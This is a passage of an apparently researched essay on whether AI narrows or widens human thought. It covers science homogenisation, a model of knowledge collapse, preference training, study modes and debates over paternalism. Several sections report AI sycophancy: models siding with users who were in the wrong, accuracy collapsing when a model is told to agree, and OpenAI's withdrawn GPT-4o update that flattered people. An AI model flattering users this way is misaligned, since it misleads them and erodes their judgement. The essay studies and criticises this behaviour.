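Published work may be less uniform than raw AI output because people edit it. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examines 44 years of papers from a leading conference on human–computer interaction. Vocabulary became richer, by 18.9% on one measure, although the theory of homogenisation predicted that it would shrink. This is good evidence against that prediction, but it doesn't show that the papers' arguments are varied, since many papers can use a rich vocabulary to make the same argument.

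### Forty-one million papers

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; later published in *Nature*) is one of the largest studies of AI's effect on the range of human thought. The researchers analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. They used a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, 310,957 papers that used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

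The researchers measured range by placing every paper in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects are close together, and calculating how widely batches of papers were spread. Batches of AI papers were spread 4.63% less widely than batches of other papers, and the difference appeared in more than 70% of over two hundred subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many researchers were working on subjects close to the same popular result without building on each other's work.

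The best explanation the researchers found was that AI needs a lot of data, so scientists who use it tend to work on subjects where data are plentiful. A scientist who wants to publish quickly has good reason to choose such a subject. But there may be hardly any data on how something first arose, so questions of that kind could lose researchers.

A Google DeepMind employee raised several objections in a comment on the blog Programmable Mutter. Papers that mention neural networks share technical words, which may place them closer together in the 768-dimensional space even if their subjects differ. AI may also suit only some subjects, so AI papers would cover less ground even if AI had led nobody to change subject. And the method misses scientists who use an AI's predictions without saying so in the abstract. He cites a study his company paid for, in which AlphaFold, its system for predicting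 protein shapes, helped researchers work on less-studied proteins. He has an interest in the answer, but one result in the study by Hao and colleagues supports him. The papers that cite an AI paper cover 3.46% more ground than those that cite a non-AI paper, as one would expect if AI papers often supply tools that many fields can use.

Another reader of the blog objects that the study counts decades-old statistics as AI. Principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data, is indeed among the most common methods the study counts as AI. The results for chatbots and other recent AI are preliminary.

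The 4.63% compares AI papers with other papers, and AI papers are only 0.75% of the total, so science as a whole has not shrunk by 4.63%. If scientists had written their AI papers in addition to everything they would have done anyway, science would cover more ground than before, even if the AI papers clustered tightly. Science narrows only if AI draws people away from other questions, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

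Other large studies of AI-based science have mixed findings. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) examined 227 million works and also found that research using AI is concentrated in a few topics. This research attracts more citations but also more retractions, so being highly cited doesn't guarantee quality. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) found that AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth for creativity, defined as being both novel and highly cited.

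Both findings can be true. A paper that applies a neural network to rock samples counts as novel because it combines two things that rarely appeared together. If five hundred geologists then do the same with similar samples, each paper may still look unusual compared with the rest of geology, but together they cover a narrow range of topics.

### How shared knowledge could collapse

AI might reduce how much people know in common, as well as the variety of their ideas. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) sets out a mathematical model of how this could happen. It distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor needs both. When she works through a hard case, she benefits from what she learns about her patient. She also adds a little to what all doctors know,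 but gets nothing for doing so. If an AI tells her what is wrong with the patient, she has less reason to work through the case, and other doctors lose her small contribution.

In the model's simplest version, a person's payoff is

payoff = P(*K*) × P(*S*) − cost of effort.

Here *K* is the stock of general knowledge, *S* is what she knows about her own case, and P turns each amount into a chance of being right. Because the two chances are multiplied, knowing a case perfectly is worthless to someone with no general knowledge. *S* has three parts:

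*S* = what she knew already + what her effort adds + what the AI adds.

The more the AI adds, the less she gains from further effort. General knowledge then changes from one generation to the next by the rule

next *K* = 1 ÷ [1 ÷ (*K* + *H*) + *d*],

where *H* is what everyone's effort adds and *d* is how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge out of date.

The outcome depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward, which economists measure as an elasticity. If the elasticity is 4, a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by about 4%. Below 4, more accurate AI leaves people with less general knowledge, but any society that starts with some will keep some. Above 4, a society can fall into a trap in which less knowledge makes effort less rewarding, so people make less effort and knowledge falls further. A society with plenty of knowledge can avoid the trap unless the AI's accuracy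 passes a threshold, beyond which general knowledge eventually falls to zero, however much the society started with.

A small example shows how much the elasticity matters. Suppose *K* is 2, people add 2 in each generation, and *d* is 0.25. In the next generation, *K* is 1 ÷ (1/4 + 0.25) = 2, so knowledge is stable. Now suppose AI permanently cuts the reward for effort by 30%. At first, people make 30% less effort if the elasticity is 1, and 83% less if it is 5, because 0.7⁵ is about 0.17. The reward then falls further as *K* falls. The percentages in the table are the chance of being right about a general question.

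| Generations after AI arrives | *K* if elasticity is 1 | *K* if elasticity is 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2.00 (84%) | 2.00 (84%) |
| 1 | 1.84 (82%) | 1.47 (78%) |
| 5 | 1.75 (81%) | 0.78 (62%) |
| 10 | 1.75 (81%) | 0.51 (52%) |
| Long run | 1.75 (81%) | 0 (0%) |

The AI's advice on particular cases remains as accurate as before in both columns, but in the second it becomes useless because nobody knows enough to apply it.

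Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that moderately accurate AI may serve people better in the long run than very accurate AI, and they consider rules that would deliberately make its advice less precise. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reply that no company would weaken its own product while its competitors improved theirs. They prefer better pooling of what people learn, which always helps in Acemoglu and colleagues' model.

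### How likely the collapse is

Nobody has measured the elasticity, so we don't know which column of the table is closer to the truth. Four is a high figure, and Kallel and El Louadi give good reasons to expect a lower one in some professions. Doctors and engineers need to keep their licences, can be sued and care about their reputations, so they won't stop learning just because a machine answers well. People without these pressures might cut back on learning much more.

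The model also leaves out people who would slow the decline. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the people in each of its generations are identical and that the generations never overlap. Real societies include older people who teach younger ones, and some people who enjoy finding things out whatever the reward.

The most direct evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite research finding that the number of questions fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. Programmers may simply have moved their reasoning to private chats, but a solution there helps other programmers only if somebody publishes it or a company trains a model on it.

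The model's assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge looks like its weakest in late 2026. AlphaFold's protein structures are available to every biologist, and AI has now proved famous theorems. Kallel and El Louadi criticise the model for fixing AI's contribution at zero, but only the basic version does this. Acemoglu and colleagues also analyse a version in which AI produces some general knowledge. In that version, general knowledge can no longer fall to zero, although more accurate AI advice still reduces it.

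In the example with an elasticity of 5, suppose AI adds 1 in each generation, half of what people used to add. *K* then settles at about 1.7 instead of vanishing. To keep it at 2, AI would have to add about 1.66, enough to replace all the missing human effort. If AI added more than that, people would end up with more general knowledge than before AI. They would also make more effort than if AI had discovered nothing, because in this model general knowledge makes studying one's own case more worthwhile.

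This is a strong reply to the prediction of total collapse, but it works better for some kinds of knowledge than others. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to produce new knowledge most easily where a computer can check the result, as in games and formal proofs. Much of what people learn from difficult cases is harder to check, such as which side effects patients tend not to mention. A discovery also adds to *K* only if people can use it, and mathematicians are still trying to understand the longest of AI's new proofs. A society could therefore gain theorems while losing practical knowledge that nobody wrote down.

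### The case for widening

AI can introduce people to ideas they would never have come across. The voter deciding about the flood wall may know of only two options, to build it or not. The Netherlands has moved dikes back and lowered floodplains to give its rivers more room, and AI can translate and explain the Dutch engineers' reports for her in minutes. If she raises this third option at a meeting, the whole town can consider it. AI translation can also help a hydrologist who writes only in Indonesian reach readers who would otherwise have ignored her.

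AI can also help specialists enter unfamiliar fields, and such moves produce many new combinations of ideas. So far there is little sign that AI has made scientists broader. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) compares subfields closer to AI with those further from it, and its estimates of extra broadening are small enough to be consistent with none.

Better AI might reverse the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found with older AI. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes models by the economist Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI makes familiar subjects easier to study, so scientists stay in them, and only very capable AI makes it worthwhile to explore unfamiliar ones. But Gans's result is also theoretical, and scientists who can explore may still choose subjects that get them cited.

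A chatbot will argue against its user's opinion whenever asked, and more patiently than most friends would. AI tools for group deliberation can also draw attention to minority views. This widens the range of arguments one person hears, but it may not widen the range across a town. If a thousand voters ask the same chatbot for the best objection to a proposed wall, most of them may get the same one. They would understand the other side better than before, but perhaps none of them would think of an objection the chatbot left out.

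Using many different models would help keep a society's thinking from narrowing. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, show mathematically that AI systems trained on local or specialised information can improve what people learn, and that replacing them with one global system makes people worse informed about at least one thing. In the experiments in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), mixed groups of people and AI found good solutions faster than groups of only people or only AI. Mixing two companies' models also helped, but less than mixing people with AI. A society therefore has a practical reason to keep people thinking for themselves, because they supply differences that a second chatbot doesn't.

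These differences are in danger of fading. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) summarises research suggesting a feedback loop, in which AI makes people's writing more alike and companies then train new models on that writing.

### Measuring the whole group

Most studies measure individuals or single texts, but the disagreement is about groups. Researchers could randomly assign whole organisations, such as a hundred town councils, to use an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that asks for people's own ideas first, or no AI. After a year, judges who didn't know which council was which would count the different proposals each had considered and rate the best few. AI would have widened thinking if councils with ordinary chatbots considered more different proposals than councils without AI, and their best ones were at least as good. If the average proposal improved but councils considered fewer different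 proposals and the best ones got worse, the councils would face the kind of social dilemma that Doshi and Hauser describe in short-story writing.

In science, the useful measure is the range of topics across all papers in a field, including those that don't use AI. Researchers could compare fields that got a powerful AI tool early with similar fields that got it later, and check whether scientists moved away from questions with little data. This would help show whether AI papers add to a field's other work or replace it.

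Kallel and El Louadi propose measuring the collapse model's elasticity as companies introduce AI to different teams at different times. The outcome to track is how much people contribute to public knowledge, such as documentation and published explanations, rather than how much work they finish. Such a study would also need to count people who stop contributing altogether and find out what others do with the time they save. If programmers who no longer answer routine questions write better guides instead, shared knowledge could grow.

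Kallel and El Louadi also suggest watching whether AI's advice gets worse in fields where people have stopped contributing. A decline would be a serious warning, but the absence of one would be less reassuring than they think, because the AI in the basic model stays accurate throughout the collapse. A better test would be to show people the AI's advice on real cases and see whether they can still tell when a general principle makes that advice wrong.

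## What companies, schools and governments produce by default

At the end of 2026, becoming a better thinker with AI still takes special effort for most people. A company learns within seconds whether a user liked an answer, but rarely learns whether that user reasons better a year later. Schools and governments have more reason to care how well people reason later, and a few have started to ask for products that build this ability.

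### How a mild preference becomes a habit

Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings. Raters compare pairs of replies, or users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a second model learns to predict which replies people will like. Training then shifts the chatbot towards replies with high predicted ratings.

This can turn a mild preference into a nearly fixed habit. Suppose students ask for help with a proof, and raters prefer a full solution to a good hint 65% of the time. In a standard version of the method,

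new odds of a solution = old odds × (65/35)^(1/β),

where β sets how firmly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. A common value is 0.1. If the model used to give solutions and hints equally often, the new odds are (65/35)¹⁰, or about 490 to 1. It would give a hint about once in 500 requests, although 35% of the ratings favoured one.

Real training usually doesn't go this far. It mixes in other goals, and a model can learn to give hints to users who seem to want them. Companies also train models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. This training rewards correct solutions whether or not a user learns anything from them.

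In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had begun to flatter people. The company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Trials with a small share of users had looked good, and OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

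Financial incentives mostly push in the same direction. A company that sells adverts earns more when people come back more often. A company that charges a flat monthly fee has less reason to want long conversations, since it pays for the computing power they use, but it still needs people to feel every month that the product has saved them trouble.

### Why the better tutor can lose

Suppose Anna, the student who let AI write her essay, can choose between two chatbots whenever an essay is due. One writes it for her, which is worth 8 points to her that evening and nothing later. The other makes her write a draft and then criticises it, which is worth 5 points that evening, because it takes longer, and another 6 by the time of the exam.

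On Sunday, planning her term, Anna counts both benefits and prefers the coach by 11 points to 8. On Thursday night she is tired, the essay is due in the morning, and she gives the later benefit a third of its proper weight. The coach is now worth 5 + 6 ÷ 3 = 7 points to her, less than the other chatbot's 8, so she opens the other chatbot.

A company that sees only which chatbot a student uses for her essays will conclude that she wants answers, even if on reflection she would choose a chatbot that coached her. If a thousand students like her each write 20 essays, the company will record 20,000 uses of the answering chatbot and none of the coach.

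The outcome depends on the numbers. If Anna gave the later benefit more than half its weight, she would choose the coach on Thursday too. People do pay for services that require effort, such as piano lessons and gyms, but they usually pay in advance, and many gym members then don't go. A company selling coaching would do best to sell it to Anna on Sunday, or to someone else, such as her school.

### Being told one is right

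Users also give good ratings to answers that agree with them. Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear "sycophancy". It matters for judgement because users who are wrong lose a chance to find out.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. A 2025 preprint of the work describes testing the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. In 51% of cases on average, the models said the poster was not in the wrong.

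The researchers also asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with an AI for eight rounds. Some talked to a model that took their side about as readily as commercial models do, and others to one that didn't. On a seven-point scale, people with the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. The flattering model's replies included the other person's point of view less often, which may explain part of the effect.

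A warning label would probably not help much. The Decoder reports that the effect was just as strong when the AI used a neutral, machine-like tone or when participants knew an AI had written the reply.

These experiments measured people's intentions immediately after one conversation. The effects were larger in another experiment, which used written scenarios, but its comparison AI sided with the people who thought the user was wrong, so some of the effect may come from criticism making people humbler. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) uses a better comparison, an AI that presents several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing.

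*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested how accurate one small model stayed under different instructions when a user kept pressing a wrong answer. The model was right 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to agree with the user.

About 200 people then each discussed policies such as a four-day week with one version of the model, and another 198 each got feedback from one version on emails they had written. Which version people used had no detectable effect on how often they changed their opinions or how good their final emails were, though with roughly 50 people per version the study could have missed moderate effects. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but rated the flattering versions no better than the ordinary one. A company may therefore gain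 little by making its chatbot more sycophantic than it already is, but lose something by making it franker.

Ratings from ordinary use suggest the same incentive. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations in which an AI might be distorting a user's beliefs or taking over their judgements. Users gave these a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. The users who leave ratings may not be typical, but their ratings are the ones a company has available for training.

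### Assisting workers or replacing them

Employers also choose between short-term output and later ability. In his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that researchers, companies and governments put too much effort into machines that imitate people and too little into machines that extend what people can do. He calls this a trap because workers replaced by the imitations lose bargaining power, and with it the means to change course.

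In "The Turing Trap", Erik Brynjolfsson imagines that the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece. Greeks would have had plenty of pots and tunics without working, but no vaccines or aeroplanes, because most progress since then came from doing new things. American tax law adds to the bias he describes towards replacing workers rather than extending what they can do. The top federal rate is 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains, and employers pay payroll tax on staff but not on software.

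The risk of losing trained staff to competitors gives employers another reason to replace people with AI. Suppose a junior hydrologist costs her firm $30,000 a year more than an AI that does the same work, and takes three years to become an expert. Once she is an expert, she brings whichever firm employs her $150,000 more than she costs. Training her costs $90,000, so it is worthwhile for the industry as a whole. But if half of new experts leave for a competitor, the firm can expect only $75,000 back, so it uses the AI and hopes that someone else will train the experts.

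There are signs that this is happening. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in American payroll records that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds had fallen by 13% in the jobs most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed jobs. The fall was concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to automate the work. Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring in software may account for some of it.

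Assisting people can also be profitable. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI that suggested replies. They resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained most. When the software failed, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before they got it, so they had apparently learned from it. This is some of the best evidence for the hopeful case, because it comes from ordinary employees using an ordinary product at work. But that AI was an early one, and a company today could let a better model answer many customers without an agent.

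Anthropic's figures show no steady trend in whether individuals use its model Claude for augmentation or automation. On its consumer app, augmentation led by 57% to 43% in early 2025, automation led by 49% to 47% that August, and augmentation led by 52% to 45% in November. Among businesses that connected Claude to their own software, about 77% of use was automation in the August figures. Anthropic counts it as augmentation when a user keeps asking for changes to something Claude wrote, so its figures probably overstate how much thinking people do. They also predate much of the spread of AI agents.

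### Modes, scores and rules

In 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all introduced study modes, in which a chatbot asks questions and gives hints instead of a finished answer. These modes make Tom's way of working easier for anyone who wants it. But a student who chose ChatGPT's study mode can turn it off in the middle of a conversation.

The companies have published little about how many people use these modes. Experience with older teaching software isn't encouraging. In *The 5 Percent Problem* (2024), Laurence Holt looked at studies of several popular mathematics programs, whose makers reported good gains among pupils who used them as recommended. Only about 5% of pupils did, even though their schools had provided the software. Those pupils may have been the keenest to start with, in which case the programs caused less of the gains.

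Benchmarks could give companies something else to compete on. Models did poorly at supporting learning on ImpactBench. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model encourages learning and leaves important decisions to the user, among other things. It found low to moderate support for human agency overall, and more capable models weren't consistently better. A school could use such scores to choose a product, but they measure how the model behaves, and a company could raise its score by adding a token question before each answer. A score based on what users can do a month later would be harder to game but much more expensive to produce.

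The "Positive Alignment" programme, which Laukkonen and colleagues set out in May 2026, would change what companies train models to do. It starts from the premise that people's preferences often differ from what is good for them, since users may prefer flattery to truth or a quick answer to understanding. Training that only prevents harm doesn't solve this, because a model can follow every safety rule and still be a poor influence over years of use. The programme proposes tests of good outcomes, training data chosen for wisdom as well as harmlessness, and models that remember a user's long-term goals. Laukkonen and colleagues present it as a research agenda rather than a full solution, and tests of good outcomes are only beginning to appear.

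Schools and governments are in a better position to act because they can decide in advance what students will use. When Estonia began providing AI to upper-secondary students in September 2025, it had OpenAI adapt ChatGPT to respond with questions instead of direct answers. A government that buys for a whole country can get a product that few individuals would have asked for, though students can still use the ordinary version at home.

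China has directly restricted students' use of AI. In May 2025 its education ministry told schools that primary pupils should not use open-ended generative AI on their own. A month later, during the national university entrance exam, several Chinese companies turned off their chatbots' ability to answer questions from photographs. A company acting alone would have risked losing customers to its rivals, but the risk was small when the main ones acted together. Homework is harder to protect because students do it all year and out of teachers' sight.

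Schools can also make the delayed benefit arrive sooner. If Anna had to defend her essay aloud on Friday morning, the coach would be more useful to her on Thursday night. This takes teachers' time, but it doesn't require detecting AI use or changing any company's product.

### What OpenAI has committed itself to

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, revises the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. Human agency is now one of five values, along with faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and care. OpenAI uses the term to mean strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

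日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026) describes the most relevant new rule, which applies when users ask for something that conflicts with a skill they have said they want to build. The model should briefly explain the trade-off, then let them choose whether it does the work for them or with them. It should not turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture.

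In another example in the Spec, a user who once asked the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait, rather than order the cake straight away or refuse. If Tom told ChatGPT in September to make him write his own drafts, and in November asked it for a finished essay, it should ask him much the same thing.

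Anna has never mentioned wanting to write better, so the rule about skills doesn't apply to her. The Spec does criticise a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", in a passage that *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. The same passage lets a model point out consequences a user may have overlooked. The model could therefore tell Anna that writing the essay herself would prepare her for the exam, but it could also just write the essay.

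Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thinks the new Spec is much like the old one. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. Anna's request is difficult because she hasn't asked to learn anything, but her teacher set the essay so that she would learn something.

Most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). A company could presumably use OpenAI's models to build a homework app that never mentions the trade-off. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Researchers could check its progress by running a test such as ImpactBench on each new model, both with users who say they want to learn and with users who don't.

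### Who may decide that a user should struggle?

A nurse who has just finished a night shift asks a chatbot to write to her landlord about a broken boiler. If it asks to see her own draft first, she would be right to be annoyed. She wants the boiler fixed, and she knows better than a software company which of her abilities are worth practicing.

Any product that makes people think when they have asked for an answer is open to the objection that it is paternalistic. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some ChatGPT users valued even its sycophantic validation as support in difficult times, while others complained that they could no longer trust its opinion of anything.

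Laukkonen and colleagues reply that users can authorise such help themselves. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which a person asks a system to hold them to their own long-term goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. People already hire doctors and lawyers for their judgement while keeping the final decision. The reply works well if Anna asks the chatbot on Sunday to refuse to write her essays, because it then respects her wishes by reminding her of that request on Thursday.

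It works less well for people who never open the settings, and they may be the majority. The best evidence on them comes from pensions. Madrian and Shea (2001) studied an American company that changed how staff joined its retirement savings plan. When new employees had to sign up, 49% were in the plan after roughly a year or less. When the company enrolled them unless they objected, 86% were. Many people who hadn't signed up were evidently content to save, so we can't assume that users who leave the settings alone would rather have answers than learn.

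A chatbot that simply answers questions isn't neutral either, because the company chose that default for its users without asking them. Consent can make guidance legitimate for people who want it, but it doesn't settle what to give everyone else.

One solution is to make everyone choose. Carroll and colleagues (2009) found that when a company required new employees to say yes or no to its savings plan, 69% joined within three months, compared with 41% when employees had to sign up on their own initiative. A chatbot could likewise ask each new user whether they want finished work or help doing it themselves, with separate questions for study and chores, and the nurse would still get her letter.

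Saving is easier than studying, though. An employee who joins a pension plan can forget about it, while a student with a coaching chatbot has to make an effort every time they use it. Many people might accept the coaching setting and turn it off a week later.

The objection is weakest for children. Parents and teachers already make them practise things they would rather skip, and few people think a ten-year-old should decide whether to learn to write. The objection is strongest for adults doing ordinary chores. Most of the disagreement is about students and junior employees, who are old enough to choose but may not yet know which skills they will need.

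### Who gets the benefit

An AI tutor can now match human experts for a few cents a session, so cost is a smaller obstacle to good tutoring. But students still need a good internet connection to use one, and AI use is much lower in developing countries than in rich ones. Within rich countries, the school a student attends affects whether anyone shows them how to use AI well. In 2025 the Sutton Trust, a British education charity, found that 45% of private-school teachers in England had received formal training in AI, compared with 21% of state-school teachers.

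What people already know also matters. The inexperienced support agents gained most from AI, but their work was fairly routine and the suggestions were usually good. Running a business is less predictable. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues (2024) gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser. Owners who had been doing well did about 15% better with it, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. Both groups had the same access, so the difference must come from what they asked or how they used the advice.

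Better defaults could narrow such gaps. In Madrian and Shea's study, automatic enrolment most helped the young and the low-paid, who had been least likely to sign up. If coaching worked the same way, making it the default would most help students with nobody at home to recommend it.

A 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues is evidence against this hope. The researchers asked 199 people to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal by swapping an ingredient, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide for themselves before seeing the advice, or wait for it. These designs reduced reliance on bad advice more than explanations did. But they were less helpful to people who don't enjoy thinking, and participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best.

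A default that makes everyone stop and think could therefore improve judgement on average but still widen the gap between people who like thinking and people who avoid it. To help the second group, a chatbot would probably have to make the effort more enjoyable, as good teachers do. That may be possible, since the students in Contractor and Reyes's experiment enjoyed their essay more when they had ChatGPT.
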